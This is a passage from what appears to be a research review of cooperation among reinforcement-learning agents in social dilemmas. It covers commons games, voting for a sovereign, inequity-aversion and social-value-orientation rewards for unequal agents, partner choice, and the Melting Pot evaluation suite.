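But a group may also need to exclude others to protect cooperation. In one test in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of scenarios for testing trained agents with unfamiliar partners, five agents share an open commons with two newcomers that overharvest. The five are meant to harvest sustainably and tag the newcomers whenever they come too close to a patch. Tagging serves cooperation here because the five also limit their own harvest and target agents that would otherwise destroy the patches for everyone, whereas the lone tagger drove others off to keep the apples for itself.

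People also divide shared resources into territories. Perolat and colleagues cite fisheries, as well as laboratory experiments in which participants in a similar game often cooperated by splitting up the resource. Dividing a resource is easier to call cooperation when everyone gets a productive area than when eleven out of twelve are left on depleted ground.

The recovery among the twelve equal taggers is also weak evidence of cooperation. They sustained the stock, but after thousands of episodes they collected only slightly more than when they acted at random. A direct test would freeze the trained agents' policies and turn off their beams. If the agents still left enough apples for regrowth, they would have learned some restraint that didn't depend on keeping rivals away. The experiment without tagging is not such a test, because its agents trained without beams.

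### Submission to a common authority

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people could escape constant conflict by handing their power to a sovereign. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019) tested a version of this idea with reinforcement learners. Authority was also concentrated in this experiment, but the agents had to vote for it, and the authority did not compete with them for the resource.

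Four agents take turns moving on a grid of 16 squares and claim the squares they pass through. On its turn, an agent earns one point for each square it owns. It gains 10 points if it invades another agent's square, and that agent loses 25. Ordinary Q-learners kept invading each other, and their scores improved only slowly and irregularly.

Long then made three changes. Agents now learned from one another's experience as well as their own. After each round, they could vote to defer to the sovereign, and if at least three of the four did so, all four had to stay where they were and collect points from their land until the next vote. A successful vote also earned every agent a bonus, including any that voted against it, while agents that voted to defer in a failed vote lost 10 points. With these changes, the agents soon voted reliably to defer, their scores rose, and invasions fell to zero.

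The fall to zero is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because agents cannot invade at all after a successful vote. They learned to vote for a rule that binds everyone. Long ran the experiment only three times and did not test the changes separately. The ordinary learners could also vote and receive the bonus, but they did not learn from it, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the authority and how much from the different way of learning.

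The dilemma was also milder than the choice of whether to tag in the commons game, where an agent earned more by tagging no matter what the others did. When Long matched the trained policies against each other in 15 runs, about two thirds of the resulting payoff tables were Stag Hunts, so agents mainly needed assurance that the others would cooperate, which a binding vote provides.

The largest difference from the single-tagger experiment is that the sovereign is a rule of the game. It pays bonuses but owns no land and cannot enrich itself, so the experiment tests the effect of impartial authority, not of a powerful agent with its own interests. Long suggests making the sovereign a separate agent in future work.

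In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied nine language-model agents of unequal strength that needed food to survive and could farm, trade or rob each other. The agents began by robbing one another, but later submitted to one of the nine in return for protection, and conflict gave way to peaceful cooperation. However, the prompt told the agents that they desired peace and stability as well as survival and status, which may partly explain why they submitted.

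## Do fairness incentives still work when learners are unequal?

The learners in Perolat and colleagues' commons game earned reward only for their own apples. Researchers can make such learners more cooperative by adding a reward term that compares each agent's earnings with everyone else's. Two common versions, inequity aversion and social value orientation, raised cooperation in some groups of identical agents. Both give agents a reason to reduce any gap in earnings, whatever its cause. This can backfire when some agents earn three times as much as others for the same apple.

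### Inequity aversion

The economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999 that many people dislike earning less than others and also, usually less strongly, dislike earning more. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned this model into a reward for reinforcement learners. In a group of N agents, agent i learns from the adjusted reward

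uᵢ = rᵢ − (α / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0).

Here rᵢ is the ordinary reward, such as 1 for an apple, and the sums run over all other agents j. The α term lowers an agent's reward when others are ahead of it, and the β term lowers it when the agent is ahead of others. Hughes and colleagues liken the first to envy and the second to guilt.

Agents rarely eat at the same moment, so the formula compares their recent earnings, e. Each step multiplies an agent's e by a fixed factor, then adds whatever the agent just earned. With a factor of 0.891, an apple eaten ten steps ago still counts for about 0.32 of its original value.

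Which term helps depends on the dilemma. In Cleanup, five agents eat apples that grow only if somebody clears waste from the water supply, and clearing waste earns no reward. An agent with the guilt term loses reward if it eats while others clean. It can reduce the loss by cleaning, because the others then have more to eat. When all five agents had the guilt term, two cleaned consistently and the group did much better than groups of ordinary learners. The envy term did not help in Cleanup.

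Envy worked better in Harvest, a version of the commons game in which a hit from the beam takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter. When just one of the five agents had the envy term, it fined overharvesters enough to make the harvest sustainable. The fines also took away a large part of what the agents earned from apples.

Both terms stopped helping when Hughes and colleagues delayed them. This suggests that they work by penalising an agent soon after a selfish act. The natural penalty, a shortage of apples, comes much later, and a learner has trouble linking it to the act that caused it.

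A smaller experiment in the same paper tests the envy term when neither agent caused the inequality. Two agents are in separate rooms, and one room starts with twice as many apples. The agent with fewer apples can press a button that removes all the apples its neighbour has not yet collected. Pressing the button earned no reward, so ordinary learners had no reason to press it, but agents with the envy term pressed it.

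### Social value orientation

In psychology, social value orientation describes how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists people who maximise their own success, their lead over others, the welfare of the group, or the benefit to others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, made it a training reward by expressing the division as an angle:

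θᵢ = arctan(average reward of the others / reward of agent i).

At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets as much as the others do on average, and at 90° it gets nothing. Each agent has a target angle and learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − w |target − θᵢ|,

where w sets how much a deviation costs. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. One of the two games was Cleanup. The other, HarvestPatch, is a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples.

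| Target angles in the population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

When every agent had a target of 90°, most worked for the group while a few collected the rewards. Populations with mixed targets shared the rewards more evenly. In a mixed HarvestPatch population that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch and kept further from other agents. These agents had different targets but received the same reward for each apple.

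Populations with a target of 45°, which rewards equal earnings, did barely better than selfish ones. They might have done better with a different w, because McKee and colleagues chose w by testing populations with a target of 90°. The weak result still matters here because the main experiment with unequal agents also used 45°.

### Four unequal games

Demir, Aydın and colleagues ran that experiment in *Fairness over Equality*. They call a sequential social dilemma asymmetric if at least one of the payoffs R, T, S and P differs between two agents and the game is still a dilemma for both.

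They used two games. In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent collect coins of both colours. Normally, any coin earns 1, but taking a coin of the partner's colour costs the partner 2, so cooperating means collecting only one's own colour. In their version of Harvest, ten agents share the apples, and the beam puts its target in time-out instead of fining it. Demir and colleagues made each game unequal in two ways:

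| Game | Unequal feature | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Reward | One agent earns 1.5 per coin and loses 3 when its partner takes one of its coins. The other earns 0.5 and loses 1. |
| Coins | Action | When one agent takes its partner's coin, only coins of its own colour appear for the next 25 steps. |
| Harvest | Reward | Five agents earn 1.5 per apple and five earn 0.5. |
| Harvest | Action | Five agents have a wider beam than the other five. |

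To check that these games were still dilemmas, they forced varying numbers of agents to cooperate. Agents of both types earned more by defecting.

Q-learners with no fairness term did not learn to cooperate. In Coins with unequal rewards, they took coins of either colour, and their average return settled at zero because each agent's gains and losses cancel when both take half the coins of each colour. Out of four coins, the high-reward agent earns 3 from the two it takes and loses 3 when its partner takes a coin of its colour. The low-reward agent earns 1 and loses 1.

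Being able to do more than its partner could even hurt an agent. In the second version of Coins, one agent could make coins of its own colour appear, but it earned less than its partner because the partner took most of the extra coins.

In Harvest with unequal rewards, plain learners overharvested, and low-reward agents tagged more often than high-reward ones. Demir and colleagues cite human studies that also found less cooperation when payoffs were unequal, but those studies differ on whether advantaged or disadvantaged players defect more.

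### Why comparing raw rewards can encourage defection

Demir and colleagues illustrate the problem with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoffs are years in prison. Prisoner B has a previous conviction and serves five more years than A would in the same position. The last column shows the payoffs after the correction described below.

| Outcome | Payoffs (A, B) | A's lead over B | Normalised payoffs (A, B) |
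|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −6 | 5 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Only B defects | −3, −5 | 2 | 0, 1 |
| Only A defects | 0, −8 | 8 | 1, 0 |
| Both defect | −2, −7 | 5 | 0.33, 0.33 |

B is five years worse off when both cooperate, although A has done nothing to cause this. If B defects against a cooperating A, the gap shrinks to two years. An envy term therefore rewards B for defecting. With α = 1, B's adjusted reward is −6 − 5 = −11 if both cooperate and −5 − 2 = −7 if only B defects. The envy term raises B's gain from defecting from 1 to 4, whether A cooperates or defects.

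The guilt term pushes A toward cooperating instead. If β is above 1/3, A does better by cooperating whatever B does. The two terms together can therefore lead A to cooperate while B exploits it.

### What the fairness terms did

Inequity aversion failed most visibly in Harvest with unequal rewards. The low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Sustainability among the high-reward agents was high, probably because half the group had stopped harvesting rather than because the high-reward agents showed restraint.

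The size of the penalty helps explain this failure. Suppose every agent eats one apple every ten steps. With the settings that Demir and colleagues used (α = 3 and a factor of 0.891 for past earnings), a low-reward agent earns 0.05 points per step from apples but loses at least 1.5 to the envy term. The penalty is about 30 times the agent's income, even though no one has taken more than a fair share of the apples.

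The low-reward agents probably stopped moving because the penalty depended so much on what the others ate that these agents could not learn which of their own actions helped. Stopping was not a better strategy, since an idle agent falls even further behind and doesn't reduce its penalty.

Unequal rewards are the most likely cause of the failure in Demir and colleagues' experiment, because inequity aversion did better than plain learning when they ran their own Harvest with ten equal agents. But inequity aversion can also fail among identical agents. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), identical agents trained with it in a similar game with fines almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. In Cleanup, a strong guilt term made identical agents stop eating, possibly because an agent that has just eaten appears far ahead of one that is cleaning.

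Social value orientation led to higher returns and less tagging than inequity aversion in the same game, but high-reward agents spent more time out of play than low-reward agents. The two groups tagged equally often, so Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were targeting the high-reward ones.

The formula gives low-reward agents a reason to tag high-reward ones. If all ten agents eat equally often, a low-reward agent has an angle of about 65°, which is 20° above its target. It can get closer by eating more or by stopping others from eating. Tagging a high-reward agent reduces the others' average earnings three times as much as tagging a low-reward one. But the evidence for deliberate targeting is indirect, because Demir and colleagues did not report who tagged whom. High-reward agents may also have tagged one another.

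The fairness terms helped in some settings. When some agents had wider beams, inequity aversion improved returns, peace and sustainability compared with plain learning, but it widened the gap on these measures between the agents with wider beams and the others.

In Coins with unequal rewards, inequity aversion produced some cooperation but worked less well for the high-reward agent, possibly because a low-reward agent closes the gap quickly by taking its partner's coins. For each coin it takes, it gains 0.5 and the partner loses 3. Social value orientation helped only a little. It had also done worse than inequity aversion when the agents were equal, so inequality explains only part of its weakness.

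### Three corrections

Demir and colleagues changed both methods in three ways.

The first change is normalisation. Before comparing agents, the method places each agent's recent earnings on a scale from that agent's own lowest value to its own highest:

êᵢ = (eᵢ − lowest eᵢ so far) / (highest eᵢ so far − lowest eᵢ so far).

In the prison example, B's payoffs run from −8 to −5, so the −6 B gets from mutual cooperation normalises to 0.67, two thirds of the way up that range. A's payoffs run from −3 to 0, so its −1 also normalises to 0.67. The gap disappears when both cooperate. If only B defects, B moves ahead of A and incurs the guilt penalty instead of being rewarded for reducing the gap. Normalisation changes only the comparison, so defecting still spares B a year in prison, and β must be above 1 for guilt to outweigh that gain.

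The second change gives each agent its own weight, which multiplies either α and β or w. Demir and colleagues argue that agents with more influence over the game should have a stronger incentive to cooperate. In Harvest with inequity aversion, for example, high-reward and wide-beam agents had a weight of 6, and the others had a weight of 4.

The third change limits what agents know about each other's rewards. In the original methods, every agent knows the current rewards of all the others. In the corrected versions, an agent knows the current rewards only of agents it can see. For the rest, it copies the most recent estimate held by any agent in view, so some of its information is out of date.

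With all three changes, both agents in Coins with unequal rewards learned to collect only their own coins under inequity aversion, and mostly did so under social value orientation. In Harvest with unequal rewards, the low-reward agents harvested again under inequity aversion, and the difference in time spent out of play disappeared under social value orientation. When actions were unequal, agents with the corrected incentives learned to cooperate faster in Coins, and the two types of agent behaved more alike in Harvest.

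### Which correction helped?

Demir and colleagues did not test the three changes separately, but some details narrow down which ones helped. In Coins, each agent sees the whole grid, so limiting information to visible agents changes nothing, and the improvement must have come from normalisation, the weights, or both. In Harvest with unequal beams, the two types of agent had no clear difference in their range of earnings, so normalisation treated them nearly alike. The weights or the local information probably did more to even out their behaviour.

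The weights are the least convincing part of the method. Demir and colleagues set them by hand for each game and did not always follow their own principle. In the second version of Coins, the agent that can control which coins appear has more influence, but its weight was lower than its ordinary partner's: 8 against 13.5 under inequity aversion, and 1.5 against 4.5 under social value orientation. If the weights depend on trial and error, it is unclear how a designer would choose them for a new game. Demir and colleagues suggest that agents could learn them during training.

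The size of the improvement is also hard to judge. The results are averages over ten training runs, shown mainly as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

Normalisation has its own weakness. It treats an agent's low best result the same way whether the agent gets less reward from each apple or others have always kept it from the apples. In the single-tagger experiment, for instance, the eleven agents on depleted ground would have had low best results, so a poor harvest could have looked satisfactory on their own scales.

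### Should unequal agents earn the same?

Normalisation allows some agents to earn less than others. A low-reward agent that matches its own best performance counts as equal to a high-reward agent that matches its own, though it may earn a third as much. Demir and colleagues compare their approach to progressive taxation, but the comparison fits the weights, which require more of advantaged agents, better than normalisation, which leaves the difference in income unchanged.

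La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, take the opposite view, that a disadvantage should not affect what an agent can expect to earn. Some agents in their harvesting game move more slowly than others. During training, they penalise the gap between slow and fast agents in both past and predicted future rewards. The penalty made the outcome fairer by this standard, but both groups lost a similar proportion of their rewards.

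This is compatible with the failure in Harvest because the penalties differ. La Malfa and colleagues penalised the gap between two known groups, whereas inequity aversion penalises an agent for every other agent that earns more or less than it does. Equal earnings may be a workable goal even if inequity aversion is a bad way to reach it.

An outside party can also reduce the gap in outcomes. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) had a central principal learn payment contracts for unequal agents in a sequential social dilemma. They report that the contracts equalised outcomes without reducing overall performance.

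Instead of comparing raw rewards, each agent in Mohamed and colleagues' work learns to predict its own reward and applies that prediction to what it sees others do. An agent that earns 1 per apple therefore counts another agent's apple as 1, even if the other earns 2 for it. Two agents that eat equally often then appear equal, much as they do after normalisation.

They tested this in Cleanup with five agents, two of which earned 2 per apple. With inequity aversion, the poorest agent earned 224 when agents used their own predictions and 117 when they compared true rewards. The high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others under both methods. Comparing true rewards did not lead agents to close the gap, but their guilt term was weak, so this was a mild test of the problem that Demir and colleagues found.

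### Inequality from the start

As in the single-tagger experiment, the agents in all of these studies were unequal from the start of training and had no earlier cooperation to lose. To test whether cooperation breaks down, researchers could train ten equal agents until they harvest sustainably and then cut the reward per apple for five of them. The cut could also cause problems for the corrected method, because normalisation uses the highest earnings an agent has had so far. If that record carries over from before the cut, an agent whose reward was cut will appear to be doing badly even if it eats as many apples as before. The envy term would then penalise it for a gap that nobody's defection caused, which is the problem normalisation was meant to solve.

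## What happens when agents need their partners less, or can leave them?

In the commons games, a learner could often collect more if some of the other agents left, but in other social dilemmas, an agent earns more with a partner than without one. Researchers have varied how much a partner is worth to a learner, and have let learners choose or leave their partners. Learners cooperated more when partners were worth more. The option to leave also increased cooperation, but mainly when the two partners already earned something by staying together.

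### The value of a hunting partner

In Wolfpack, a game by Leibo and colleagues, two learners (the wolves) chase a prey across a grid. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a fixed distance of the prey (the capture radius) receives a reward. A lone wolf gets r_lone, but if both wolves are within the radius, each gets a higher reward, r_team. This reflects the idea that two wolves can guard the carcass from scavengers, which might take it from a lone wolf.

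The ratio r_team/r_lone determines how much a wolf gains from having its partner nearby. Suppose a wolf reaches the prey first and can either catch it at once or wait 50 steps for its partner. With the default discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 50 steps away is worth about 0.61 of the same reward now. Waiting is therefore better only if r_team is more than about 1.65 times r_lone, even if the prey can't escape. If the partner needs 20 steps, the ratio only has to exceed about 1.22. A larger radius shortens the wait because the partner doesn't have to come as close.

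Leibo and colleagues trained new wolves at each combination of bonus and radius, and measured the average number of wolves within the radius at each capture. This number fell as the bonus or the radius shrank. The bonus effect is better evidence about dependence, because the radius also determines which wolves are counted. A wider radius would include more wolves by chance even if they hunted exactly as before, which may explain part of the radius effect.

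The wolves learned two ways of hunting together. In one, they first found each other and then went after the prey as a pair. In the other, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before catching it.

When Leibo and colleagues matched cooperative wolves with lone hunters, the payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma in some settings and Chicken or Stag Hunt in others. Changing the bonus or radius can therefore change the kind of dilemma, and so the motive for hunting alone.

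Larger neural networks made wolves more cooperative, the opposite of their effect in Gathering, because in the wolves' game cooperating is harder than acting alone. A wolf hunting alone can ignore its partner, but to hunt jointly it has to track its partner's position and adjust its own moves.

A wolf may therefore hunt alone because it gains too little from a partner or because it never learned to work with one. Failure to learn probably explains some of the lone hunting, since wolves with larger neural networks cooperated more at the same bonus. Wolves that stored more past experience also cooperated more, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to having more chance to learn to coordinate.

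The effect of patience is harder to explain. Wolves that gave more weight to future rewards hunted alone more often, although the waiting example suggests the opposite. Leibo and colleagues explain why patience encourages defection in Gathering, but their explanation does not apply to Wolfpack.

### Choosing a partner

The two wolves cannot replace each other, but the learners in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) can choose their partners. In every round, each agent picks another agent and plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with it once, for the usual payoffs (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, T = 4). It can see what each of the others did in its latest game. The agent it picks cannot refuse. Agents earn rewards only from playing the game, not from picking a good partner.

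When agents met at random, they all learned to defect. When they could choose, the population went through four phases:

| Training episodes | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Up to about 2,500 | Agents pick partners poorly and learn to defect. |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | Agents learn to pick recent cooperators, mostly to exploit them. |
| 5,000 to 15,000 | More agents retaliate against defectors. Mutual cooperation becomes the most common outcome at about 10,000 episodes. |
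| After 15,000 | Most interactions are cooperative, and the population is largely stable. |

Tit-for-tat was the strategy that spread in the later phases. An agent using it cooperates with a partner that cooperated in its latest game and defects against one that defected.

Partner choice and retaliation together lower a defector's payoff. Each agent picks one partner per round, so on average each is also picked once. If everyone else plays tit-for-tat, a cooperator earns 3 from the game it starts and 3 from the game another agent starts with it. A known defector that nobody picks earns only 1, from the game it starts. Partner choice therefore makes an agent depend less on any single partner and more on its reputation among all of them.

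Retaliation also hurts the agent that carries it out. Other agents see only an agent's latest move, so one that has just punished a defector looks like a defector itself, and fewer agents pick it in the next round. Agents that always cooperated avoided this problem and earned the most, but they relied on the tit-for-tat players to keep defectors in check.

Cooperation also depended on how often agents tried random moves. If they did so too rarely, the population did not reach the cooperative phase even after twice as many episodes. Too many random moves took it through the phases faster but left it less cooperative in the end. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that cooperation fell as random exploration increased, especially when the payoffs favoured defection. However, its agents, which all used the same policy, kept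 cooperating when they explored little.

### When the threat to leave works

Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied two learners, either of which could end the relationship. At each step, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. A defector paired with a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. While the two are apart, both earn 0, and they can reconnect only if both choose to.

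Two agents that learned everything from scratch did not learn to cooperate, even when they could leave at every step. This may be because two defectors earn 0 whether they stay together or part, so neither loses anything if the other leaves.

The result changed when Ueshima and colleagues made one agent cooperate all the time but let it learn when to leave. If it could never leave, or could leave only at every second step, its partner learned to exploit it. If it could leave at every step, mutual cooperation declined after about 100,000 episodes but then recovered. By then the partner stood to lose by defecting, since over a ten-step episode it earned 10 by always cooperating but would earn only 2 if it defected in the first step and the other agent left for good.

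In another test, one agent always connected with a partner that had just cooperated and left one that had just defected, but this rule alone did not lead the pair to cooperate. Ueshima and colleagues conclude that agents first learn to cooperate, then learn to avoid defectors, and that avoiding defectors strengthens cooperation.

*Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and Zeng, 2024) tested a population of 900 learners that could refuse to play with each other. Each agent has four neighbours on a grid and plays with a neighbour only if both agree. An agent receives a reward of 1 for mutual cooperation, b for exploiting a cooperator, and 0 otherwise.

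When the temptation to defect, b, was 1.1, nearly all agents learned to cooperate whether or not they could refuse their neighbours. At b = 1.2, 98 percent cooperated if they could refuse and only 18 percent if they could not. But at b = 1.26, even when agents could refuse, only 29.4 percent were cooperating at the end of training.

Ren and Zeng trained a new population for each value of b, so this fall is a difference between populations rather than cooperators giving up. It is also weak evidence about dependence, because b changes the gain from exploiting a neighbour. A cooperator loses 1 when a cooperating neighbour defects or leaves, regardless of b.

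Such a small change in temptation can matter because a higher b probably leaves fewer clusters of cooperators early in training. About half the agents cooperate at first, but this share drops before they have learned whom to avoid. Small clusters of cooperators survive the drop and later expand, unless defectors take over first.

Longer memory helped agents keep cooperating despite the temptation to defect. Agents that could see the last four rounds still cooperated at b = 1.22. Among agents that could see only the last round, cooperation fell from 0.64 at b = 1.20 to 0.19 at b = 1.22.

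Refusing a defector brings no immediate gain in this game, since a cooperator gets 0 either way. In Ueshima and colleagues' game, by contrast, a victim that leaves avoids losing 1 per step. The learning signal for Ren and Zeng's agents also included the population's average payoff for the move they had not made, so it is unclear whether agents that learn only from their own payoffs would cooperate as much.

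### When one partner needs the other more

The threat to leave is weaker if only one side would suffer. *Generosity, Selfishness and Exploitation as Optimal Greedy Strategies for Resource Sharing* (Mazzolini and Celani, 2019) calculated the best strategies for two players with unequal needs. Their model draws on vampire bats, which share blood with roost mates that have failed to feed.

In each round, one player gathers food and decides how to divide it. It can split the food equally or keep a larger share, (1 + δ)/2. A player that gets too little becomes exhausted and gathers nothing on its next turn. The first player is the gatherer with probability (1 + s)/2, so s measures how unequal the two are. Both players care only about their own food, discounted by γ per round. Equal sharing by both is the best strategy if

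γ > 2δ / (1 − |s| + 2δ).

When δ = 0.5, a selfish gatherer keeps three quarters of the food. If γ = 0.8 and both players gather equally often (s = 0), the threshold is 0.5, which is below γ, so both do better by sharing equally. If the first player gathers 90 percent of the time (s = 0.8), the threshold rises to about 0.83, which is above γ. The first player then does better by keeping three quarters, because it rarely relies on its partner for food. The second player still shares equally on its few turns, because it would lose its main source of food if the first became exhausted.

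Mazzolini and Celani solved equations rather than training agents, so their result does not show what learners would do. With s = 0 in this example, mutual selfishness is also stable, meaning that neither player gains by being the only one to share. Learners that start out keeping most of their food might never discover that both would do better by sharing.

The amount of food also matters, because sharing is worthwhile only if an equal share keeps the partner healthy and a selfish share does not. If a player needs half a unit to stay healthy and δ is 0.5, each trip must bring in at least 1 unit but less than 2. With less food, even an equal share cannot keep the partner healthy. With more, the partner stays healthy on a quarter of the food, so the gatherer can be selfish without risk.

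*Cooperative control of environmental extremes by artificial intelligent agents* (2022) reports a similar pattern among agents that learned to control forest fires together. Cooperation was highest when trees grew back with a probability of 0.06, but it had collapsed at 0.1, where fires spread too fast for the group to contain and individual strategies worked better. It also collapsed when there were too few trees or no fires. Without fires, agents presumably had no need for joint control.

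### When help cannot be returned directly

Tit-for-tat between two agents works only if each can help the other. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) studies circular dilemmas, in which each agent can help the next one in a circle but gets help only from the one before it.

Their game, Collect, has four agents, each in its own room with coloured coins. An agent that picks up a coin of another agent's colour loses 1, and the other agent gains 2. In the circular version, A's room contains only B's coins, B's room only C's, C's room only D's, and D's room only A's. If each agent picks up one coin, each gains 1 overall. If A stops while the others continue, A gets 2 and B loses 1.

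Ordinary tit-for-tat fails here. A pays to help B, gets nothing back from B and stops, although B may be helping C. Le Gléau and colleagues therefore designed a graph-based version that keeps track of who can help whom and who is actually helping. At each step, an agent using it does the following:

1. It adjusts its willingness to help each other agent according to how much help that agent has given to anyone.
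2. It adjusts its own total effort according to how much help it has received.
3. It searches for loops along which its help can travel through other agents and return to it.
4. It helps the next agent on the loops that carry the most help.

If C stops helping D, the loop breaks and A reduces its help to B. If there is another loop without C, A can use that one.

Le Gléau and colleagues compared four rules in the circular game and in a version where agents could help each other in pairs. The results below are rewards per 100 steps. "Gain from cooperating" is how much more an agent earns by cooperating than by defecting when the other three follow the rule. The last column compares following the rule with defecting when the other three agents defect.

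| Rule | Total reward (pairs) | Total reward (circle) | Gain from cooperating (circle) | Among defectors (circle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2.5 | 2.1 | −15.5 | −1.0 |
| Ordinary tit-for-tat | 64.1 | 5.8 | −18.0 | −1.2 |
| Graph-based tit-for-tat | 67.1 | 65.3 | 18.8 | −0.4 |
| Always cooperate | 67.8 | 67.8 | −17.8 | −15.2 |

Graph-based tit-for-tat earned almost as much in the circle as unconditional cooperation and made defection unprofitable, but it requires information about who is cooperating. Agents that had to infer this from behaviour still earned a total reward of 57.9 in the circle, against 64.9 for agents that received the information. However, their gain from cooperating was −16.0 and their result among defectors was −14.1, so they were almost as easy to exploit as agents that always cooperate. The total reward does not reflect this weakness because it is measured when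 all four agents follow the same rule.

The agents also did not learn to retaliate. They were trained with reinforcement learning to collect coins for themselves or for others, and then followed the designers' rule for choosing whom to help.

### Reducing dependence after cooperation has formed

None of these experiments trained learners to cooperate and then made them need each other less. Such a test is hard to find elsewhere in reinforcement learning research.

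The closest experiment uses a version of Collect that changes halfway through a run. For 250 steps, agents can help each other in pairs. The game then switches to a circle, and an agent's old partner no longer has any of its coins. This changes whom an agent depends on, but not how much it depends on others. Agents that had to work out who could help whom did better than mutual defectors, but much worse than agents that already knew. Total reward does not show whether the agents without this knowledge kept trying to help their old partners, and their policies were not trained during the run.

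Altmann and colleagues changed the rewards while agents were learning but preserved the dilemma, so the agents had as much reason as before to want a cooperative partner.

In *The coupling effect between the environment and strategies drives the emergence* (2023), cooperation formed and collapsed within a single run, although the rules stayed the same and the experimenters did not make partners less valuable. All agents lost 1 per round until the share of cooperators reached a threshold, which happened by chance in round 689. Rewards then became positive. An agent that then tried defecting at random still received a reward of 1, so its estimate of the value of defecting rose. Cooperation probably collapsed because many agents learned that one agent's contribution makes no difference as long as enough others cooperate.

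Researchers could test this directly in Wolfpack by training wolves with a team reward five times the lone reward until they hunt together, then cutting it to twice the lone reward. In the example with a 50-step wait, it would still be better to wait for a partner, so wolves that began to hunt alone would be giving up a benefit of cooperation. If the team reward fell to the level of the lone reward, hunting alone would be the sensible response.

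Wolves with frozen policies could not react to the cut in reward, because they see only the grid, which does not show the reward's size. Joint hunting could therefore decline only through further learning. As in any within-run test, a parallel group would have to keep the old reward for comparison.

A similar test could show whether partner choice maintains cooperation or is only needed to start it. Researchers could let the agents in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment choose partners for 15,000 episodes, by which point most cooperate, and then pair them at random. Tit-for-tat players would still retaliate against defectors at first, so cooperation might last for a while, but agents could no longer deprive defectors of games by avoiding them.

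## Does trained cooperation survive a change of partners?

Most experiments so far have measured cooperation among agents that trained together. These agents can come to rely on each other's habits, so a group that harvests carefully may do badly once strangers join it. Melting Pot, a collection of test games built mainly at DeepMind, places trained agents among partners they have never met. In some tests, groups that had learned to cooperate lost most of their advantage. Their scores alone don't show whether they stopped cooperating or the strangers exploited them.

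### How Melting Pot tests agents

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) builds each test, called a scenario, from two parts. The substrate is the physical environment, made up of the map, the objects on it and the rules. The background population is a set of agents that the test designers trained in advance. The agents being tested are called focal agents.

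A test has five steps:

1. Researchers train a group of agents on the substrate, without access to the background population. In the published comparisons, each agent trained for a billion steps.
2. They freeze the agents' policies.
3. They place some of these agents in a scenario with background agents. The focal agents can react to what they see, but they no longer learn.
4. They calculate the average total reward of the focal agents, called the focal per-capita return. The background agents' rewards do not count.
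5. They rescale this return so that different scenarios can be compared:

score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return).

The lowest return usually comes from an agent that acts at random, and the highest from an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on the scenario to maximise its own reward. But a score of 1 is not always a good result. Exploiters did badly in the open commons and in Clean Up, a game where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, because they acted selfishly in games that require cooperation.

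Melting Pot tests focal agents after their learning has stopped, so it cannot show whether their cooperation would decline if they kept learning among their new partners.

### Being in the majority or the minority

Leibo and colleagues give the example of a carmaker that does not know whether its self-driving cars will be rare or common on the road. Melting Pot covers both cases. In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the background agents and can largely determine how the group behaves. In visitor mode, they are the minority and mostly have to adapt.

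Two Clean Up scenarios from *Melting Pot 2.0* call for different behavior from the focal agents. In the first, three focal agents join four altruists that spend much of their time cleaning and rarely eat. The focal agents do best by eating, which is also best for the group because the river is already clean. In the second, four focal agents play with three free riders that never clean, so the focal agents must do all the cleaning to protect the harvest. An agent that always cleans or never cleans will do poorly in one of the scenarios, so scoring well in both requires noticing what the others are doing.

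The 2021 version also has a universalization mode, in which copies of a single policy control every player. This mode shows whether a group depends on a fixed division of labour. For example, two cleaners and five eaters may do well together, but seven copies of an eater would soon have no apples.

*Melting Pot 2.0* added roles, which can give agents different observations and actions. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents grow red, green and blue berries, and their roles determine which colour they prefer. A berry of the preferred colour earns 2 points and any other berry earns 1. Agents can replant unripe berries in another colour, and a berry ripens faster when the map has more berries of its colour.

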